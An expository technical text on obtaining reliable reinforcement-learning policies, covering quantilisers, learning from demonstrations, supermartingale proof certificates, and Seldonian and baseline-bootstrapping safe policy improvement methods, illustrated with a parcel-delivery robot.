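If the demonstrator causes harm in 0.1% of runs, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 causes harm in at most 1%, even if the reward estimate favours harmful plans. The quantiliser's divergence from the demonstrator can be as high as ln 10, or about 2.3. A policy constrained only to keep its divergence below 2.3 could cause harm in about 43% of runs.

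The same formula gives only a weak bound on ordinary failures. If the demonstrator fails 6% of the time, q = 0.1 allows a failure rate of up to 60%. The bound also applies only if the agent chooses a whole plan at once. If it quantilises each of 100 actions separately, the permitted factor of 10 can compound with each action, which makes the bound meaningless.

Another cautious approach is to act only when the demonstrator's choice is clear and otherwise ask for help. Suppose the learner has a list of K deterministic policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. In each state, the learner acts if all the remaining policies agree and asks if they don't, so it always does what the demonstrator would do. Each answer eliminates at least one policy, so the learner asks at most K − 1 questions in its lifetime, or 26 for the parcel robot's 27 plans.

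Here the learner succeeds with exactly the same probability as the demonstrator, which none of the other methods guarantees. But this requires the strong assumption that the demonstrator's policy is on the learner's list. If it isn't, the remaining policies may all agree on the wrong action, and the learner won't ask the demonstrator. The learner also needs time to wait for a reply, which a robot that is already skidding doesn't have.

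### Inferring rules from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also reveal unwritten rules. The evidence is strongest when a demonstrator avoids something that would have helped. For the parcel robot's driver, crossing the yard is safer than any other route and at least as fast. If a driver who was free to cross would do so on at least half of all deliveries, the chance of that driver avoiding the yard ten times in a row is at most one in 1,024, so a ban is a much better explanation. If the yard were slow and dangerous, the same ten runs would be no evidence of a ban, since any sensible driver would stay out anyway.

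*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) infers more complicated rules and represents them as automata, the machines that also track progress through a temporal-logic formula. In the paper's example, an agent on an eight-by-eight grid has to avoid lava and reach a recharging tile. Wind pushes the agent into water, and it then detours to a drying tile, although a direct route to the recharging tile is available. The detour makes sense if the task also requires the agent to dry off between water and recharging.

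Their algorithm measures the surprise of a demonstration, −ln P, where P is the probability that an agent pursuing a proposed task would produce it. The algorithm then repeats a cycle:

1. Propose a small automaton that agrees with a set of runs labelled as passes or failures. The set starts out empty.
2. Look for a run whose label, if reversed, would make the demonstrations less surprising.
3. Add that run to the set with its new label, and propose another automaton.

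The search prefers small automata, so an extra rule has to explain enough to justify its size. If a rule raises the probability of the detour from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, it reduces the surprise by ln 100, or 4.6. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report that one or two demonstrations were enough to identify a task, even when the recordings were incomplete. The method also allows for a demonstrator who sometimes fails.

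Such a rule is the best explanation found for the demonstrations, with no stated level of confidence that it is correct, so a policy that reliably satisfies it may still not do what the demonstrator intended. But a person can check the rule before training begins, as with a hand-written formula.

Other methods start with known specifications and use demonstrations to learn how to satisfy them. Wen's dissertation combines inverse reinforcement learning with temporal-logic formulas as side information. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023) uses signal temporal logic, which can describe continuous quantities and time limits. For each formula, a run has a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula with some margin and negative if it violates it. The method ranks imperfect demonstrations by these values, infers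 a reward from the ranking and trains a policy on that reward. It then uses the policy's own runs to improve the reward, so the policy may end up better than the demonstrations.

Training maximises the sum of the robustness values minus λ times the differences between them, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The second term discourages a policy from doing very well on one formula and badly on another, but it doesn't always prevent a violation. With λ = 0.5, a run with values of 3, 3 and −0.1 scores 2.8, although it violates the third formula. A run with 0.1 on all three satisfies every formula but scores only 0.3, so the user still has to count how many runs satisfy all the formulas.

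### Doing better than the demonstrator

A perfect imitation of a driver who fails 6% of the time also fails 6% of the time. Discarding the failed demonstrations may not help much. Suppose a driver chooses SSS and RRS half the time each, and so succeeds in 89.9% of runs. A clone trained only on the successful runs chooses RRS slightly more often and succeeds in 90.1%. The gain is small because most of the runs that used the riskier plan succeeded, so they stay in the data.

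Random slips are a more hopeful case. If a driver takes the right action 95% of the time in every state and various wrong ones otherwise, a learner could in principle recognise the right action and take it every time. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how much data this takes in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. If each action has probability η of being noise, the number of recorded runs needed can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − η)ᴴ, where H is the number of steps. Only a fraction (1 − η)ᴴ of the runs is certain to be free of noise. For 100 steps, the factor is about 170 with 5% noise and about 5 billion with 20%.

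If a learner can query the noisy demonstrator in states the learner itself visits, the number of rounds it needs grows only with H². In tests on adding 31 numbers and on school mathematics problems, this approach clearly outperformed cloning when the demonstrator was noisy. The theory requires either that the learner knows the noise or that the underlying demonstrator is consistent and the noise isn't too concentrated on one wrong action, since a mistake made every time looks the same as a deliberate choice.

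Reinforcement learning can correct consistent mistakes too, because it learns from results. Learning from scratch is slow when only success is rewarded, but a clone that already succeeds 60% of the time gets useful feedback at once. For example, an agent that started as a clone of the driver who alternates between SSS and RRS could learn from the results that RRS works more often, which would raise its success rate from 89.9% to 94.1%. Such an improvement requires a success test that matches the task, enough trial runs, and a clone that at least occasionally tries something better than its usual behaviour.

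Bounds that assume the policy resembles the demonstrator no longer apply once the policy has moved away. A divergence penalty preserves part of the guarantee, but it limits improvement as much as deterioration. If the demonstrator succeeds 60% of the time and the policy's success rate can differ by at most ten percentage points, the policy can't reach 95%. Without such a limit, the demonstrator's record is no longer evidence of the policy's reliability, so the owner needs new trial runs.

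After a clone is trained further, trial runs can again bound its success rate, but they don't bound anything the success test leaves out. Suppose the owner never mentions that the yard is off limits, because the driver has always avoided it. A faithful clone avoids it too. If the owner then trains the clone further with a reward for on-time deliveries, it may start driving through the yard, raising its success rate from 94.1% to 99.7%. The new figure is correct, but every delivery now breaks a rule that the clone used to follow. To keep such a rule, the owner has to state it as a constraint before the further training begins.

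## Proving success with a mathematical certificate

Trial runs bound a policy's success rate from outcomes alone. An owner who also has a model of the environment can try to prove a bound instead. The model checker that tested plans for the flag-collecting robot did this by checking every state of a small model, but a swinging pendulum has infinitely many possible angles and speeds, so its states can't be checked one by one. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, which proves something about all possible runs, from falsification, which searches for a bad run and proves nothing if it doesn't find one.

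One way to verify a policy is to assign a number to every state and prove that the number tends to fall as the policy runs. The function that assigns the numbers is the certificate. Anyone who has the model can check the certificate, however its author found it.

### A value that falls on average

A ranking supermartingale is a function V that is never negative and satisfies

E[ V(next state) ] ≤ V(state) − ε

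in every state outside the target, for some fixed ε above 0. The average covers everything that chance might do in the next step while the policy chooses the action. (A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value is never above its current value.) An unlucky step may raise V, as long as the average falls by at least ε.

If such a function exists, the policy reaches the target with probability 1. Every step before arrival lowers the expected value by at least ε, and the value can't go below zero, so

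expected number of steps to the target ≤ V(start) / ε.

If there were even a small chance of never arriving, the expected number of steps would be infinite.

Suppose the robot has to open a door by pressing a button that works, on average, once in a million presses. Let V be 1,000,000 while the door is closed and 0 once it is open. A press lowers the expected value of V to 999,999, so ε is 1. This proves that the door opens with probability 1, after at most a million presses on average.

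Computer scientists first used ranking supermartingales to prove that programs with random choices eventually stop. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) applied them to neural policies in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, and showed that the probability of needing t steps or more is at most V(start)/(εt). For the door, the chance of needing ten million presses or more is therefore at most 10%. The true chance is about 0.005%. Lechner and colleagues also proved a sharper bound for systems that can't move far in one step.

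### Allowing for failure

The parcel robot has no ranking supermartingale, because every route carries some risk of a breakdown. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a version for policies that sometimes fail. To prove a success probability of at least p, a reach-avoid supermartingale V must meet these conditions:

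- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every state where a run can start.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- V falls by at least ε on average in every state outside the target where it is below 1/(1 − p).

With p = 0.99, V has to grow from at most 1 to at least 100 before a run can fail. V doesn't grow on average, so the chance of this is at most 1 in 100 by Ville's inequality, which also underlies the betting tests for trial runs. A run also can't go on forever without either failing or reaching the target, because V falls by ε on average at each step. So at least 99% of runs must reach the target.

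The same argument works for any p below 1. The bound covers every permitted starting state and sets no time limit.

### Proving a bound for a corridor

Suppose a robot has to cross three cells to reach its target. At each step it advances with probability 0.9, stays where it is with probability 0.099 and falls off the edge with probability 0.001. Let V be 0 at the target and 100 after a fall, and require a decrease of exactly 0.1 per step. If vₖ is the value with k cells left to cross, then

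vₖ = 0.9vₖ₋₁ + 0.099vₖ + 0.001 × 100 + 0.1.

Solving for vₖ gives (0.9vₖ₋₁ + 0.2) / 0.901. Since v₀ is 0, the other values follow one by one.

| Cells left | Value | Expected value after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.665 | 0.565 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.344 |
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.122 |

The starting value is about 0.67, which is below 1, and the value after a fall is 100, which equals 1/(1 − 0.99). The robot therefore succeeds at least 99% of the time. Its true success probability is (0.9/0.901)³, or about 0.9967.

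Part of the difference comes from rounding the starting value up to 1. The value has to grow about 150-fold to get from 0.665 to 100, so the same function actually proves 0.9933. The required decrease explains the rest. In this corridor,

V(start) = 100 × probability of a fall + 0.1 × expected number of steps,

and each term contributes about 0.33. If the designer requires a decrease of only 0.001, the starting value falls to 0.336 and the proved probability rises to 0.9966. But the bound on the expected number of steps, V(start)/ε, then rises from 6.7 to 336, while the true number is 3.3.

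A larger ε also leaves room for errors in the model. If the risk of a fall were 0.002 per step instead of 0.001, the values in the table would still decrease on average in every cell, so they would still prove a 0.99 probability of success. The certificate with ε = 0.001 would become invalid if the risk rose by only about 1%, from 0.001 to 0.00101.

### Training a policy and its certificate together

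Three equations are enough for the corridor, but a pendulum needs a value for every combination of angle and speed. Researchers therefore use a second neural network as the certificate. Žikelić and colleagues train it in a loop between a learner and a verifier:

1. An ordinary algorithm, PPO, trains a policy with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in unsafe states.
2. The learner trains the second network to satisfy the certificate's conditions on a set of sample states.
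3. The verifier, a conventional program, checks the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If they all hold, the loop ends with a proof. Otherwise the verifier adds the states where a condition failed to the learner's set, and both networks train again.

If time runs out before the learner finds a certificate, the user learns little about the policy. It may be unreliable, or it may be reliable but lack a certificate that the learner can find.

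The verifier can't test infinitely many states one at a time, so it tests the points of a grid and limits how much can change between them. A function's Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. From the constants for the environment, the policy and V, the verifier calculates a number K. If every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, it is enough to check that

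E[ V(next state) ] < V(state) − τK

at each point. With K = 10 and τ = 0.01, the expected value has to fall by more than 0.1. If V is steep or the policy changes its actions abruptly, K is large and the grid has to be finer, so the learner also penalises large Lipschitz constants.

At each grid point, the verifier computes an upper bound on the average of the neural network V over random disturbances, because the average itself has no simple formula. It divides the possible disturbances into small cells, finds an upper limit on V for each cell and adds up these limits, weighted by the cells' probabilities. The result is never below the true average, whereas averaging over sampled disturbances would give only a statistical bound.

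Lechner and colleagues used an earlier form of the loop that learned a certificate for a fixed policy. They obtained proofs for two systems with two-dimensional states, one of them a pendulum with random disturbances. Žikelić and colleagues then proved success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for a task with two obstacles. Each run had a three-hour limit.

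In another experiment, Žikelić and colleagues started with policies given only a fifth of the usual initial training. When they kept these policies fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When the loop could also change the policy, it proved 96.7% for the simple system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum. The 96.7% is higher than the 93.3% proved for the same system with a better-trained starting policy, so the results seem to depend on how well the search happens to go as well as on the initial policy.

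### Proving probabilities close to 1

High success probabilities make the certificate very steep. For p = 0.999999, V has to rise from at most 1 at the start to at least a million in unsafe states. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to output the logarithm of the certificate instead. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8, and the condition for a decrease becomes

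ln E[ exp V(next state) ] ≤ V(state) − ε.

In one of their examples, this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, so a two-dimensional grid would need roughly 3,600 times fewer points.

Badings and colleagues also calculate tighter Lipschitz constants. The usual method multiplies together the largest amplification of each layer in a network, even if the next layer barely responds to the signals that the previous one amplified most. Accounting for this reduces the bound for a small example network from 10 to 6. A second technique, which treats each unit as partly passing its input on unchanged, lowers it to 4. Their verifier also saves time by refining the grid only where a finer one might help. If a condition fails at the grid point itself, a finer grid can't help, so the verifier returns the state to the learner as a counterexample.

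They ran the loop with ten random seeds per task. The policy and the certificate each had three hidden layers of 128 units.

| Task | State dimensions | Highest probability proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 seconds |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Obstacle avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
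| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 seconds |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 seconds |

These times exclude the initial training of the policies. On the harder linear system and the planar robot, one of the ten attempts ran out of time. In a preliminary test with a four-dimensional state, the method proved 99.99% within 90 minutes for five of the ten seeds. The improvement over the older method is large, since the researchers' own version of it took 721 seconds to prove only 80% for the pendulum.

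The method also worked on most policies that four other learning algorithms had trained with ordinary rewards, although no single setting suited every task. More initial training tended to make verification slightly slower. The loop still adjusts each policy, so the proof applies to the adjusted version, not the one the user supplied. The main experiments measure probabilities and running times, but not how much the adjustment reduces the reward.

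By the no-failure rule, supporting a success rate of 99.9999% at 95% confidence would take about 3 million runs without a failure. That many runs would be impractical on a physical robot, but the verifier needs a complete model anyway, and a computer could easily simulate a two-dimensional model millions of times. The better reasons to prefer a proof are that it covers the worst starting state as well as the typical one, doesn't cut runs off at a time limit, and has no confidence parameter δ.

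### Certificates for an unknown environment

All these methods need the environment's probabilities. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) covers the case where the environment can only be sampled. The goal is to prove that a fixed policy reaches its target with probability 1 in an environment with finitely many states. In such an environment, a ranking supermartingale exists if and only if the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state.

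Akshay and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn a correct certificate, or even check a proposed one, with a guarantee that depends only on δ and the number of states and actions. The cause is again a transition too rare to appear in the data. In their example, a chain of three states, the last step towards the target may be arbitrarily rare. A proposed certificate may be valid if that step exists but is invalid if it doesn't, so no algorithm can check it with such a guarantee.

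The example isn't quite enough for learning, because a learner could guess the values 2, 1 and 0, which satisfy the definition however rare the last step is. The argument works with a pair of environments. Suppose that in the first, state A rarely leads to B and B rarely leads to the target, while in the second, A and B swap roles. A valid certificate must give A the higher value in the first environment and B the higher value in the second, and a learner that has seen neither transition can't tell which order is right.

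A known p_min makes learning possible. The learner estimates a model of the environment from samples and calculates the expected number of steps from each state of that model to the target. This number serves as V. It falls by exactly 1 per step on average, because each step leaves one fewer to take.

The certificate then has to transfer from the estimated model to the real environment. Let η be the total error in the estimated probabilities, which is the sum of the absolute errors over all states, actions and next states. Let B be the largest value of V, and let ε′ be its expected decrease in the estimated model. The error can change the expected next value by at most Bη, so the certificate is valid in the real environment if

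η < ε′/B.

When the certificate is the expected number of steps, ε′ is 1 and the condition is η < 1/B. If the longest expected journey is 20 steps and η is 0.02, the expected decrease in the real environment is at least 1 − 20 × 0.02 = 0.6.

The value of p_min limits B before the learner collects any data. Let D be the largest number of transitions that the policy needs to reach the target from any state if every step goes well. Akshay and colleagues prove that a total error below (p_min/2)ᴰ/D is small enough. For p_min = 0.1, the error has to be below about 0.00004 when D = 3 and below about 10⁻¹⁴ when D = 10, which no practical amount of sampling could achieve. Akshay and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples grows exponentially with D, and leave open whether this growth is unavoidable.

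A user may not have to plan for this worst case. They can estimate the model, calculate B from it, and check whether a statistical upper bound on η is below 1/B. If it isn't, they can collect more data and try again, dividing δ among the attempts. p_min is needed only to guarantee in advance how many samples will be enough, and the transfer condition itself doesn't involve it.

Akshay and colleagues tested the transfer condition on seven small environments. They calculated V in one model, changed the probabilities slightly to create the "true" environment, and measured the smallest expected decrease there. The table shows five of them.

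| Environment | η | B | Guaranteed decrease, 1 − Bη | Smallest actual decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, all forward steps rare | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.33 | 0.50 |
| Cycle, one forward step rare | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.65 | 0.78 |
| Cycle, forward steps more common | 0.020 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Gridworld | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| 100 states, one rare transition | 0.010 | 10,667 | −105.67 | 0.96 |

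The certificate remained valid in all seven environments, although the condition held in only four. Akshay and colleagues conclude that the condition is conservative. One reason is that η sums the errors over the whole environment, while their proof requires a small error only for the action the policy takes in each state.

However, the experiments tried only one change per environment, and a different change of the same size could have invalidated some of the certificates. In the cycle where all forward steps are rare, suppose a state next to the target becomes 0.006 less likely to move to the target and 0.006 more likely to move to the state with value 200. The total error is only 0.012, but the expected next value rises by 1.2, more than the decrease of 1 that the certificate started with. The researchers also didn't estimate any of the models from samples, so they tested whether certificates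 transfer, but not the complete procedure. They leave policies that sometimes fail, such as the parcel robot's, to future work.

### Wrong models and large networks

A correct proof can still mislead a user if the model it relies on is wrong. Suppose the robot in the corridor really falls on 1% of steps instead of 0.1%, and stays in place less often. Its success probability is then 96.7%, below the proven minimum of 99%. A user couldn't detect this mistake from the certificate, so a policy with a proof needs trial runs in the real environment, just as a shielded policy does.

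A model of a physical robot may be wrong about many things besides the risk of a fall. Badings and colleagues assume that disturbances stay within known limits, which a strong gust of wind may exceed. Their policies also receive the exact state, whereas a real robot may have to infer its position from a camera. Newer work deals with some of the uncertainty about models. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) covers models whose probabilities depend on parameters, and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers monitoring certificates while a system runs.

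The property proved may also be weaker than the user needs. A reach-avoid certificate sets no time limit, so a delivery that arrives a week late counts as a success. The expected-time bound V(start)/ε is useful only if ε is known and reasonably large, and Badings and colleagues prove that a suitable ε exists without calculating it. A designer can enforce a deadline by adding the remaining time to the state, as Farhi did for the driver, but this adds a dimension.

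Extra dimensions require much more computation because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points along each axis, a two-dimensional state needs 10,000 points and a four-dimensional one needs 100 million. A robot arm with six joints has an angle and a speed for each joint, so its grid would need 10²⁴ points. Refining only the difficult regions reduces the computation, but Badings and colleagues still list the number of dimensions as a limitation of their method.

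Larger networks are also harder to verify. Calculating the smallest valid Lipschitz constant of a neural network is intractable, so verifiers use upper bounds, which can become looser with every layer. If each layer's bound is twice as high as necessary, the product over ten layers is about 1,000 times too high, and the grid has to be about 1,000 times finer in each dimension. Other verifiers use general-purpose logical solvers instead of a grid, but Badings and colleagues note that those don't scale to large networks either.

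Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning*, avoid verifying the network by falling back on a baseline policy. The learning agent has a critic, a network that estimates how good each state is, and normally acts only if the critic can show an improvement of at least a fixed amount since the last approved state. Otherwise the baseline policy chooses the action. The critic's values can't rise above zero, so only a finite number of such improvements are possible, after which the baseline stays in control.

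Osinenko and colleagues prove that if the baseline reaches the goal with at least a given probability from every starting state, the combined agent does too, even while it is learning. The theorem doesn't cover deadlines or unsafe states on the way, and the baseline's own probability has to come from a separate proof or trial runs.

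## Releasing a policy only if it passes a test

The agent that Osinenko and colleagues designed falls back on a baseline for single actions. A training procedure can also fall back on a baseline for a whole policy. It tests the policy it has learned, and if the policy fails, the procedure returns nothing and the baseline stays in use.

### Choosing on one part of the data, testing on the other

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a procedure of this kind. The user supplies recorded runs of existing policies, a minimum performance ρ₋ and an error limit δ. The procedure has three steps:

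1. It puts a fifth of the runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It uses the training set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. It calculates a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the test set. If the bound is at least ρ₋, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The split avoids the selection effect described earlier. Any learning algorithm could supply the candidate, but Thomas and colleagues use one that predicts, from the training runs, what lower bound the test set would give for each policy it evaluates. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the best estimated performance. With few runs, this tends to select a policy that only looks good by luck and then fails the test. The researchers therefore limit how far the candidate may move from the initial policy by mixing the two. In an equal mixture,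 an action that the initial policy takes 40% of the time will be taken between 20% and 70% of the time.

### What the guarantee limits

Performance here means expected return on a scale from 0 to 1. With a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and ρ₋ = p, the guarantee is the aim from the first section:

Pr( the procedure returns a policy whose success probability is below p ) ≤ δ.

The guarantee limits how often the procedure returns an unacceptable policy. It doesn't ensure that the procedure returns any policy, so a program that always prints "No Solution Found" satisfies it.

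With δ = 0.05, the guarantee limits substandard releases to 5% of all attempts, not 5% of released policies. Suppose training goes badly, and only 10 of 1,000 attempts produce a candidate that meets the requirement. If the other 990 fall just short and each has a 5% chance of passing the test, about 50 of them pass. Even if all 10 good candidates pass too, about five out of six released policies are substandard. The guarantee still holds, because only about 5% of all attempts led to a substandard release. A user who expects most candidates to be bad should choose a much smaller δ.

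The same arithmetic applies when the procedure runs repeatedly and replaces the policy each time it finds a better one. The 2015 paper put the chance of at least one bad release over k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds, so it no longer limits the risk. The user has to set δ to 0.0025 in each round to keep the total risk over 20 rounds to at most 5%.

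### Results on Mountain Car

Thomas and colleagues tested the procedure on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They set δ to 0.05 and ρ₋ to the estimated performance of the initial policy, so a candidate had to be at least as good as that policy.

They compared three ways of calculating the lower bound. The first is a concentration inequality which, like Hoeffding's, holds without assumptions about the shape of the data's distribution. The other two are Student's t-test and the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the recorded ones. Both are common in medical research, but their bounds hold only approximately.

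With the concentration inequality, the procedure never changed the policy with 50 runs. It found improvements with 900 runs, or with 400 when it also limited how far the new policy could be from the initial one. In a version that kept collecting runs, the bootstrap allowed improvements after as few as 50. With 5,000 runs, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

The error rate stayed below 0.6% on Mountain Car, far under the permitted 5%. It was zero in a small gridworld and in a simulation of online advertising built from a company's data, although the advertising simulation was repeated only ten times. These figures come from a version that reuses old test data in later rounds, which weakens the theoretical guarantee after the first change of policy.

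### Putting the requirement on the algorithm

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, extended the idea to machine learning in general. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

for every requirement g that the user sets. D is the data, a(D) is the policy that algorithm a returns from those data, and g is positive when behaviour is unacceptable. For a required success probability p, g is p minus the policy's success probability.

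The constraint applies to the algorithm because a particular policy either meets the requirement or doesn't, whatever the user knows about it. The data are random, and so is the choice of policy based on them. The user only has to recognise bad outcomes and state how often they may happen, without finding a penalty weight that produces that frequency. "No Solution Found" counts as acceptable. (The paper's formula gives it a positive g, which must be a slip, since the text treats an algorithm that always returns it as Seldonian.)

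An algorithm that uses an approximate bound such as the t-test is only "quasi-Seldonian". Thomas and colleagues applied one to insulin doses for a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. The dose before a meal depends on two personal settings, which a doctor has to estimate. In the simulation, the doctor gives a range for each setting, and the patient uses a random pair from those ranges each day. The algorithm then evaluates 27 narrower pairs of ranges. It may adopt a pair only if, at about 95% confidence, dangerously low blood sugar is no more common with it than with the doctor's ranges. Because the 27 candidates are fixed beforehand, the algorithm tests them all with a union bound instead of splitting the data.

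An otherwise identical algorithm without the requirement always changed the treatment and often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more common in 200 trials. It sometimes changed the treatment after a month of data, often after 100 to 150 days, and nearly always after six months.

The experiment covers one simulated patient, and the algorithm used a second, similar simulator to make its estimates less noisy. Without the second simulator, it sometimes made harmful changes, though in well under 5% of trials. The requirement is also relative to the doctor's ranges, so if those ranges often cause low blood sugar, a treatment that passes may cause it just as often.

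### Recent versions of the guarantee

*SMC-ES* (2026) gives a guarantee about individual runs rather than average performance. Its algorithm aims to output a policy and a minimum return such that, with confidence 1 − δ, a run succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. A run succeeds if it breaks no safety constraint and earns at least the minimum return. For the driver with a train to catch, this guarantee is more useful than a bound on average travel time.

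*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts Seldonian guarantees with bounds on an expected value, which are tighter on average but permit occasional violations. Suppose nine data sets in ten lead to a policy that never fails, and the tenth leads to one that fails half the time. The expected failure rate is 5%, so a 5% limit on the expected value holds. A Seldonian algorithm with the same limit and δ = 0.05 couldn't behave this way, because it may return an unacceptable policy at most 5% of the time, and here that would happen 10% of the time.

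The paper also objects that a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate a policy that someone else has trained. The test can accept or reject such a policy, because the 2015 procedure allows candidates from any source, but it can't repair the policy.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Rejecting a whole policy is wasteful if data are scarce in only a few situations. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, make the decision separately for each action in each state. If an action appears fewer than N times in the records for a state, their method, SPIBB, requires the new policy to give that action the same probability as the baseline does. The new policy can distribute the remaining probability freely among the other actions.

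Suppose the baseline chooses routes A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the records contain too few trips on C. The new policy keeps C at 20% and gives the other 80% to whichever of A and B looks better in a model estimated from the records. If all three routes have too few trips, it copies the baseline in that state.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is at most ζ below the baseline's. *More for Less* (2023) gives the bound in a form equivalent to

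ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × ln( 2SA × 2^S / δ ) ) − estimated improvement.

V is the largest possible size of the return, S the number of states, A the number of actions and γ the discount factor. The first term allows for errors in the estimated model, and the second is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in that model. If the second term is larger, the new policy is better than the baseline with the stated confidence.

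This requires very large thresholds. For a five-by-five grid with four actions, returns between −1 and 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, reducing the first term to 0.1 requires N to be about 33 million. The policy could then change how often it takes an action in a state only after the data included that many records of the action in that state. In its experiments, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used N = 10 as the best compromise. At that value, the first term for the grid is about 181, although the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 2.

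The practical case for SPIBB therefore rests on experiments. In various small environments, Laroche and colleagues generated random records, trained a policy with each method and calculated its true performance, repeating the process 100,000 times. They compared the methods' average performance over all policies and over the worst 1%. The second measure shows how badly a method can fail on an unlucky data set. On randomly generated MDPs, they report that SPIBB was safer than the existing methods and performed better on average. A variant that can also drop rarely recorded actions if they look bad was even safer in most tests, although it has no guarantee.

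SPIBB avoids the products of ratios that make importance sampling inefficient on long runs. But its guarantee is relative to the baseline, so the owner also has to know how reliable the baseline is. For example, if the return is the success probability, ζ is 0.02 and the baseline succeeds at least 94% of the time, then the new policy succeeds at least 92% of the time. If the 94% and the ζ of 0.02 each hold with 95% confidence, the 92% holds with 90% confidence.

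### Ranked requirements and cautious updates

*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) combines a release test with requirements ranked by importance. In its main example, a cart has to carry an upright pole to a target. An obstacle hangs above the track, so the cart can pass only if it lets the pole tilt and then recovers. Safety comes first, meaning the pole must not fall or hit the obstacle and the cart must stay on the track. Reaching the target is second, and keeping the pole comfortably upright is third.

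Each safety requirement becomes a cost in a constrained MDP, and the agent earns the reward by reaching the target. A shaping term guides learning towards the target and comfort. It multiplies the comfort score by the target score, so comfort counts for little until the cart is close to its target. For example, a perfectly balanced pole adds 0.2 to the term when the target score is 0.2, and 0.9 when it is 0.9. Because the shaping is potential-based, comfort can affect what the agent learns first, but not which policy is optimal.

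In each round, the algorithm collects runs with the current policy and splits them into training and test sets. It updates the policy on the training set and uses the test set to calculate an upper bound on each of the new policy's safety costs. The new policy replaces the current one if every bound is below its threshold, which is usually the current policy's estimated cost. Otherwise, the algorithm trains further and tests again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it keeps the current policy.

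Berducci and Grosu compared this cautious method with an ordinary policy-gradient method on a simpler cart-pole task without the obstacle. With a well-chosen learning rate, both methods improved steadily, and the ordinary one was faster. With a rate ten times higher, the ordinary method's safety cost swung wildly, while the cautious method's kept falling with only small fluctuations. This is an advantage for someone who can't tune the learning rate by trial and error, though the evidence is five runs on an easy task. The cautious method started from a random policy, so avoiding deterioration didn't make its early policies safe.

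The claimed confidence level is too high, because the algorithm repeats its test on the same data without a correction. With δ = 0.05 and ten attempts per round, the chance of releasing a worse policy could be as high as 50%. Dividing δ by the number of attempts would fix this, but the policy would be updated less often.

### Close to the best, but unreliable

Before each episode, the certificates of Dann and colleagues bound the policy's return and its distance from the best policy, so a person can intervene if either bound isn't good enough. Steier recommends deploying a policy only when the bound on its distance from the best falls below a chosen tolerance.

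That rule works for finding a near-optimal policy, but it doesn't ensure that the policy is reliable. If the best policy succeeds 60% of the time, a policy within 0.01 of it may succeed only 59% of the time.

A user who requires 0.9 should look at the lower bound on the policy's own success probability. An upper bound on the best policy is useful too, because it helps to explain a failed test:

| Lower bound for this policy | Upper bound for the best policy | Largest possible gap | Decision if the requirement is 0.9 |
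|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 | Release the policy |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.37 | Collect more data or train further |
| 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.01 | Change the task or the requirement |

In the last row, further training is pointless because no policy can reach 0.9. A user who saw only the gap of 0.01 would think training had gone very well.

### When nothing passes

When a new policy fails the test, the obvious response is to keep the baseline, and Thomas and colleagues consider their framework most suitable where a baseline exists. The baseline also needs a recent test, because it may not meet the requirement either. For example, if roadworks have made the parcel robot's usual plan unreliable, rejecting a new plan leaves the owner with that unreliable one.

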